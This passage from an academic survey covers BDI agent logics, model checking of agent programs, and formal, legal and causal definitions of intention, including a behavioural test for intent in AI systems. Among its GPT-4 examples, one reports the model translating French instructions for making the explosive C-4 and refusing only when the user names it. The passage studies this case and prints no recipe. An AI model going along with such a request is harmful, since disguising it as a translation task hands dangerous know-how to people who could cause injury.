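MABLE systems also have to be finite and closed. The programmer fixes the number of agents in advance, and the program cannot receive input from outside while it runs. The programmer has to write any environment as another agent. Message delivery is guaranteed, so modelling the generals who depend on unreliable messengers would require an agent written to lose their messages.

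Less obviously, the attitudes themselves are weaker in MABLE than in LORA. A MABLE agent believes only what is in its set of facts, and looking up a fact involves no inference. This avoids LORA's logical omniscience, but the KD45 rules are no longer guaranteed to hold for belief. Wooldridge and colleagues note that desires and intentions matter mainly in communication, and a stored intention affects what an agent does only if the programmer writes code that consults it.

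### AgentSpeak and Agent Java PathFinder

In AgentSpeak, which Rao based on PRS, an intention is again a stack of plans under way. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, used this structure to interpret a simplified version of LORA:

- (Bel i φ) is true if φ is in the agent's belief base. If φ is not there, the agent counts as believing ¬φ.
- (Int i φ) is true if φ is a goal that one of the agent's current or suspended plans is meant to achieve.
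- (Des i φ) is true if the agent intends φ, or if φ is a goal still waiting for a plan.

Intentions therefore direct what the program does, and an agent automatically desires whatever it intends. This language treats belief more crudely than LORA does, because an agent can never be undecided, for instance about whether it is raining at its destination. The language also does not allow nested attitudes, so it cannot express the valve specification, which has a belief inside an intention.

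Bordini and colleagues tested their method on two cleaning robots in a five-by-five grid. Robot r1 looks for rubbish and carries it to r2, which burns it. Picking up a piece can fail, but never more than twice. The researchers translated the AgentSpeak program into SPIN's input language and into Java, for a checker called Java PathFinder. Five of their six specifications held. The sixth stated that whenever r1 believes there is rubbish at its own position, there will eventually be rubbish at r2's. This fails if r2 burns the last piece while r1 is still beside it, because r1 believes the rubbish is there until it updates its beliefs, but no more will ever reach r2. The error was in the specification, which had looked correct to its writers. Model checking also exposed a fault in an earlier version of the program, in which r1 behaved inconsistently if it passed more rubbish while carrying a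 piece to r2.

Both translations worked for only one agent language. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, replaced them with Agent Java PathFinder, a checker with a common layer of Java code for building interpreters for different BDI languages. One interpreter took about a week to write and another about two. The checker can also handle systems whose agents use different languages. It tests a property after each full cycle of an agent's reasoning and ignores intermediate steps in the Java code.

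All three tools checked the same property of the cleaning robots, that r1 will at some time both intend to continue its search and believe that it is searching.

| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN (Bordini and colleagues) | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| Java PathFinder (Bordini and colleagues) | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Agent Java PathFinder (Dennis and colleagues) | 23,655 | 9 hours |

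Agent Java PathFinder needed about a tenth as many states as the earlier Java version, but it was still hundreds of times slower than SPIN because each step runs many low-level Java instructions. The two Java times are not strictly comparable, since Java PathFinder had changed in between. Dennis and colleagues also checked auctions and a simple Contract Net, with at most a handful of agents, and found that the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. Like the AgentSpeak tools, their checker does not allow nested attitudes.

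### Checking agents today

Researchers still use Agent Java PathFinder for robots. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes using it to check a BDI agent with a safety role in a robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because it checks the agent's actual code before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It can check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. This property would still hold if a faulty position sensor made the robot stop in the wrong place, so a safety case also needs evidence that the robot's beliefs are accurate.

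The growth in the number of states remains a problem. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that model checking multi-agent systems can become as intractable as testing them thoroughly, and suggests using proof assistants such as Lean instead. A proof assistant checks each step of a proof, and a single proof can cover infinitely many states. Proof assistants do not solve the grounding problem, since the proof still needs a definition of what it means for the program being verified to believe or intend something.

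Agents built on language models are harder to check, because much of their decision-making takes place inside a neural network rather than in readable plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* surveys work that checks a model of the agent, in which each state records such things as the agent's task, memory and past use of tools. Some researchers build this model from records of the agent's plans, so it may omit behaviour that the agent has not yet shown. Others specify it in advance and treat the language model as a component that can return any of several outputs. A property then has to hold for all of these outputs, which gives a stronger guarantee but rules out properties that depend on the language model choosing well.

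The formulas in this work typically concern observable facts, such as whether a user has logged in, private data has leaked or the agent has exceeded its budget. A checker of this kind could establish that whenever the log shows valve 32 open, i eventually sends j a message. To check the original specification, it would also need a way to identify i's beliefs and intentions, which is a separate problem if i is a neural network.

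## What does LORA mean by an intention, and can that meaning serve for AI systems?

Anyone looking for an agent's intentions inside a neural network needs an account of what an intention is. LORA's truth clauses for desire and intention have the same form, and both attitudes obey the same rules, K and D, so these clauses and rules do not distinguish intention from desire. The difference has to come from further rules about how the attitudes relate to each other and how long an intention lasts.

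### Rules that link the attitudes

These rules follow from conditions on the sets of accessible worlds. Suppose that every desire world is also an intention world. If i intends φ, then φ is true in all of i's intention worlds and therefore in all of i's desire worlds, so i also desires φ. The condition therefore gives (Int i φ) ⇒ (Des i φ). The direction is easy to get wrong because the attitude with the larger set of worlds has fewer contents.

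Desire and belief can be linked in the same way.

| Name | Condition | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong realism | every belief world is a desire world | (Des i φ) ⇒ (Bel i φ) |
| Realism | every desire world is a belief world | (Bel i φ) ⇒ (Des i φ) |
| Weak realism | at least one world is both | (Bel i φ) ⇒ ¬(Des i ¬φ) |

Under weak realism, at least one world is both a belief world and a desire world for i. If i believes φ, then φ is true in that world, so ¬φ is false there and i does not desire ¬φ. The names of the realism conditions vary between authors and even within one chapter, where Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" both for Rao and Georgeff's rule, in which desire implies belief, and for Cohen and Levesque's, in which belief implies desire.

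Under realism, an agent that believes a strike has begun must also desire that it has begun, though it may want the strike to end later. Strong realism, in the simple form shown in the table, would stop an agent from desiring anything it did not already believe. Rao and Georgeff avoid this with a weaker condition, that each belief world has at least one subworld among the desire worlds. If i desires E◇φ, the subworld contains a path on which φ becomes true. The belief world contains all of the subworld's paths, so E◇φ is true there too, and i believes that what it desires is possible. The argument fails for A◇φ, because the belief world may have other paths on which φ never becomes true. This is why the traveller could intend to be certain of arriving on time while believing only that arriving on time was possible.

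Rao and Georgeff apply the same condition to the relation between desires and intentions. They also consider a rule that an agent does any simple action it intends to do next. Meyer and colleagues find this rule too strict, since an agent may have reason to postpone the action.

### When an agent may drop an intention

Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies with formulas of the same shape:

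(Int i A◇φ) ⇒ A((Int i A◇φ) W χ)

If an agent intends that φ eventually come true, it keeps that intention on every future path unless some condition χ becomes true. The strategies differ only in what χ is.

| Strategy | χ | The agent may drop the intention once it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | (Bel i φ) | believes φ is true |
| Single-minded | (Bel i φ) ∨ ¬(Bel i E◇φ) | believes φ is true, or no longer believes φ is possible |
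| Open-minded | (Bel i φ) ∨ ¬(Des i E◇φ) | believes φ is true, or no longer desires that φ be possible |

If a strike stops every bus and train, a single-minded traveller who hears about it may drop the intention to arrive on time, but a blindly committed one must keep it. An open-minded traveller must keep it for as long as they still want to arrive on time. Strong realism requires an agent that desires E◇φ to believe E◇φ, so a traveller who no longer believes they can arrive on time must give up the desire, and may then drop the intention.

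Since W never requires χ to happen, an agent could satisfy any of these formulas by keeping its intention forever. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a rule that every intention ends at some point on every path. Together with blind commitment, this implies A◇(Bel i φ), because the intention has to end and cannot end before the agent believes φ. But the belief may be false, and if φ is impossible, a blindly committed agent that obeys the rule must eventually believe, wrongly, that it has succeeded.

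A rule about ending "at some point" also leaves the timing open. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot that puts off shopping for dinner until just before the shop closes, then is delayed by an open bridge and arrives too late. They store each intention as an action paired with a time, and require the agent to believe that it can carry out all its intended actions together. But suppose the robot can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both, and intends to buy one and then the other. If it can only do this by robbing a bank in between, the stored beliefs and intentions may, oddly, entail that it will rob the bank, however much it would like to avoid that.

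Cohen and Levesque made persistence part of the definition of intention. Meyer and colleagues give a simplified version, which starts from a preference operator that obeys realism and builds up in three steps:

- Agent i has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ be true eventually and believes that φ is false now.
- It has φ as a persistent goal if, in addition, it will keep this achievement goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
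- It intends φ if φ is a persistent goal and i believes that some action of its own will bring φ about.

On this definition, whether an agent has an intention today depends partly on what it does later, so an agent that will give up too early has no intention now. The original definition is more lenient because it lets the agent drop a goal for some further reason. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student who has forgotten the dormitory key plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, the first can abandon the climb, although it is neither done nor impossible.

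### The dentist and the side-effect problem

Someone who goes to the dentist to have a tooth pulled may expect pain without intending it. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a page from an online survey of agent theories, uses this case to illustrate the side-effect problem, in which a logic implies that an agent intends the consequences it foresees of what it intends. The following model avoids the problem. It simplifies each world to a single outcome instead of a tree.

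| World | Tooth pulled | Pain | Belief world | Intention world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | no | no | yes | no |
| w3 | yes | no | no | yes |

The patient believes that pulling the tooth brings pain, because pain occurs in every belief world where the tooth is pulled. The patient intends the pulling, which happens in both w1 and w3, but not the pain, because there is none in w3.

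The patient doesn't intend the pain only because the intention worlds include w3, a world that the patient believes to be impossible. If we apply realism to intention, every intention world must be a belief world. This excludes w3, and w2 cannot replace it because the tooth stays in. Only w1 is left, so the patient intends the pain. The same holds for any φ and ψ. If i believes that φ implies ψ, the implication is true in all its belief worlds, and therefore in all its intention worlds. By rule K, an agent that intends φ then also intends ψ.

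Rao and Georgeff's subworld condition does not imply that the patient intends the pain. It requires each belief world to have a subworld among the intention worlds, and also allows other intention worlds, such as one where the tooth comes out painlessly. But if the patient's intention worlds were only pruned copies of its belief worlds, as the traveller's were, the patient would intend the pain, because pruning removes paths and cannot add a painless extraction.

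Adding worlds does not stop an agent from intending the logical consequences of what it intends, because those consequences are true in every world where the intention is fulfilled. In LORA, an agent that intends the tooth to be pulled therefore also intends that the tooth be pulled or the surgery burn down. This is logical omniscience again, and it is harder to excuse for intentions than for beliefs. One can idealise an agent as having worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, but even a perfect reasoner does not aim at most of what follows from its plans.

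Cohen and Levesque's definition avoids counting some side effects as intended, but not all. A patient who already has toothache does not believe that pain is absent, so pain cannot be an achievement goal. A patient who might hear about anaesthetics before the appointment could stop expecting pain, so pain need not be a persistent goal. Meyer and colleagues accordingly report that, in this logic, intending φ and believing that φ implies ψ do not together entail intending ψ. But a patient may be free of pain now and keep believing, until the tooth is out, that pulling it will hurt. Since preference obeys realism, this patient prefers the eventual pain along with the eventual extraction, and meets every condition for intending both.

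A more thorough solution is neighbourhood semantics, which Su and colleagues used in a variant of Cohen and Levesque's logic. It replaces the set of accessible worlds with a list of sets of worlds. The agent intends φ if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. For the patient, the list would contain {w1, w3}, the worlds where the tooth comes out, but not {w1}, the only world with pain. The list doesn't have to include supersets of the sets on it, so the agent need not intend what follows from its intentions.

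According to Meyer and colleagues, the drawback of neighbourhood semantics is that intending "φ and ψ" no longer implies intending φ. A patient could intend to have the tooth pulled and replaced without intending to have it pulled. Neighbourhood semantics still cannot distinguish logically equivalent formulas, because they are true in the same worlds. If φ logically implies ψ, then φ is equivalent to "φ and ψ", so an agent that intends φ also intends "φ and ψ". If the logic also let the agent split up that conjunction, the agent would have to intend ψ.

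### Intent in criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American criminal law, which distinguishes direct from oblique intent. Direct intent covers what a person aims at and the necessary means to it, while oblique intent covers side effects that the person regards as virtually certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance may not want the passengers to die, but obliquely intends their deaths. In some cases that is enough for murder. In Ashton's milder example, a dentist's patient who expects pain obliquely intends it.

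So the result that logicians regard as a defect is close to one that a court may need. Realism is still a poor model of oblique intent because it makes an agent intend everything it believes, including that today is Tuesday, whereas Ashton requires the agent's action, or the result the agent aims at, to cause the side effect. LORA also has only one intention operator, so it cannot express that the extraction was the aim and the pain was a by-product.

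Strong realism conflicts with how the law treats long shots. In law, an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. If we represent chance by separate worlds, as Rao and Georgeff do when they convert decision trees, then in some of the assassin's belief worlds the wind will carry any shot wide. Because a hit is not possible in every belief world, he does not believe that one is possible, and under strong realism he cannot intend it. Weak realism would allow the intention.

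Under Ashton's own definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and has the result as an aim. The aim may be explicit, or it may be implicit because the agent had an alternative less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, the implicit version is too broad. A patient who goes to the dentist would directly intend the pain, because staying at home is less likely to hurt, yet Ashton elsewhere classes that pain as obliquely intended.

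### Causal definitions

Another approach derives intent from what the agent would have done in different circumstances. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models, in which equations describe how some variables depend on others. They assume the agent maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its chosen action made no difference to that outcome.

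Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea. In their definition, a policy π is a rule by which the agent chooses its action, and a setting e fixes everything in the model that is due to chance. Let EU(π) be the expected utility of π according to the agent's own causal model. With π, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if:

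1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O and, for each variable V in Y, a set of settings w_V. The setting e belongs to w_V for every V in O.
2. Some alternative policy π̂, from a chosen reference set, would be at least as good as π if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed. Formally, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ | Y), where the right-hand side fixes each V in Y, in the settings w_V, at the value it would have had under π.
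3. No proper subset of Y, or of any w_V, satisfies condition 2.

In the dentist example, suppose that losing the bad tooth is worth 10 to the patient and the pain is worth −3. Going produces both and is worth 7, while staying at home produces neither and is worth 0. No chance is involved, so there is only one setting. If we guarantee the extraction anyway, staying at home is worth 10, which is more than going. With no guarantee, staying is worth only 0, so the extraction alone is a minimal set and the patient intends it. If we guarantee only the pain, staying is worth −3 and the patient still prefers to go. If we guarantee both, staying is worth 7, the same as going. This satisfies condition 2 but violates condition 3, because guaranteeing the extraction alone was enough, so the patient does not intend the pain.

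LORA can give the same answer, but only if someone has put w3 among the intention worlds. Under this definition, the answer follows from the patient's preferences and beliefs about what causes what. The definition also distinguishes means from side effects. If the dentist could find the bad tooth only by seeing where it hurt, guaranteeing the pain would lead to the extraction even without the patient's visit, so the patient would intend the pain too.

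These answers depend on which variables the model includes. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man stops it before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. In another example, a student studies for good grades, which lead to a job. Both are worth having, but by their definition the student intends only the grades, because guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job. Ward and colleagues' conditions give the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which amounts to adjusting the model until the answer looks right.

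By design, both definitions leave out oblique intent. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the plane bomber and finds that he does not intend the passengers' deaths. It proposes an additional definition for such side effects.

Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. LORA's operator also covers intentions for the future, such as a traveller's intention on Monday to take Friday's train. Ashton requires some action before there is intent, so nobody intends to win the lottery until they have bought a ticket. A separate definition, for future conduct, requires that the agent foresees a situation in which it would intend the result, and is already committed to acting if that situation arises. Ashton suggests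 that this commitment may be easier to prove for a program that no longer learns than for a person. The commitment strategies cover when an agent may change its mind, which these definitions leave out.

### Testing a system for intent

The utilities and causal beliefs of a trained neural network are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It replaces condition 2 with a test of whether the system changes its policy when someone guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system maximises expected utility under any change to its environment and departs from an alternative policy only for a strictly better one.

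They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it passes the test.

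Ward and colleagues then tried the test on the language model GPT-4, guaranteeing an outcome by mentioning it in the prompt:

- A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. By the test, it intended the user to get help.
- GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana", and hints at a long yellow fruit. It stops when the user mentions a banana but continues when the user mentions an apple. It therefore intended "banana" and not "apple".
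- A further instruction states that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steers the user towards "monkey" first, then moves on to "banana". By the test, it intended the intermediate step.
- GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, it refuses. By the test, it had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

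These are single exchanges, with no repeated trials or success rates, so they illustrate the method but do not measure its reliability. The last exchange shows the method's main weakness, which is that a sentence in a prompt cannot guarantee an outcome and also changes what the model responds to. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Under the first explanation GPT-4 did not intend to teach the user, but under the second it may have. The test cannot show which is right unless we already know what the model believed, and the test was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

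The approaches thus need different information about a system, and they disagree about the dentist.

| Approach | What one must know | Does the patient intend the pain? |
|---|---|---|
| LORA, with no rule linking belief and intention | its intention worlds | only if there is pain in all of them |
| LORA, with every intention world a belief world | its belief and intention worlds | yes |
| Ashton, oblique intent | its predictions, and that it intends some other result | yes |
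| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | its causal beliefs, probabilities and utilities, and which alternatives to compare | no |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural test | how it acts when outcomes are guaranteed, and a causal model that matches its own | no, if it would still go when the pain was certain anyway |

The first two rows are the hardest to apply to a trained network, because nobody has a systematic way to identify intention worlds from its weights. The behavioural test is the easiest to apply, but only to systems whose circumstances one can change.

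None of these definitions builds on LORA. Their authors know the wider BDI tradition, mostly through Cohen and Levesque, and their objections to it also apply to LORA. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot express utilities or counterfactuals. Ashton associates BDI software with symbolic AI and wants definitions that work for any design. Ward and colleagues consider BDI frameworks unsuitable for machine learning systems because these frameworks usually take intention as primitive and do not easily accommodate statistical learning.

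Programmers still use BDI when they want an explicit record of an agent's attitudes. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a vocabulary for recording which beliefs motivated a desire and which desire an intention fulfils, and combines it with language models. Such a record describes a network's intentions only if the network acts on it. Wooldridge also co-wrote *Reasoning about causality in games* (2023), one of the two papers from which Ward and colleagues take their causal models.
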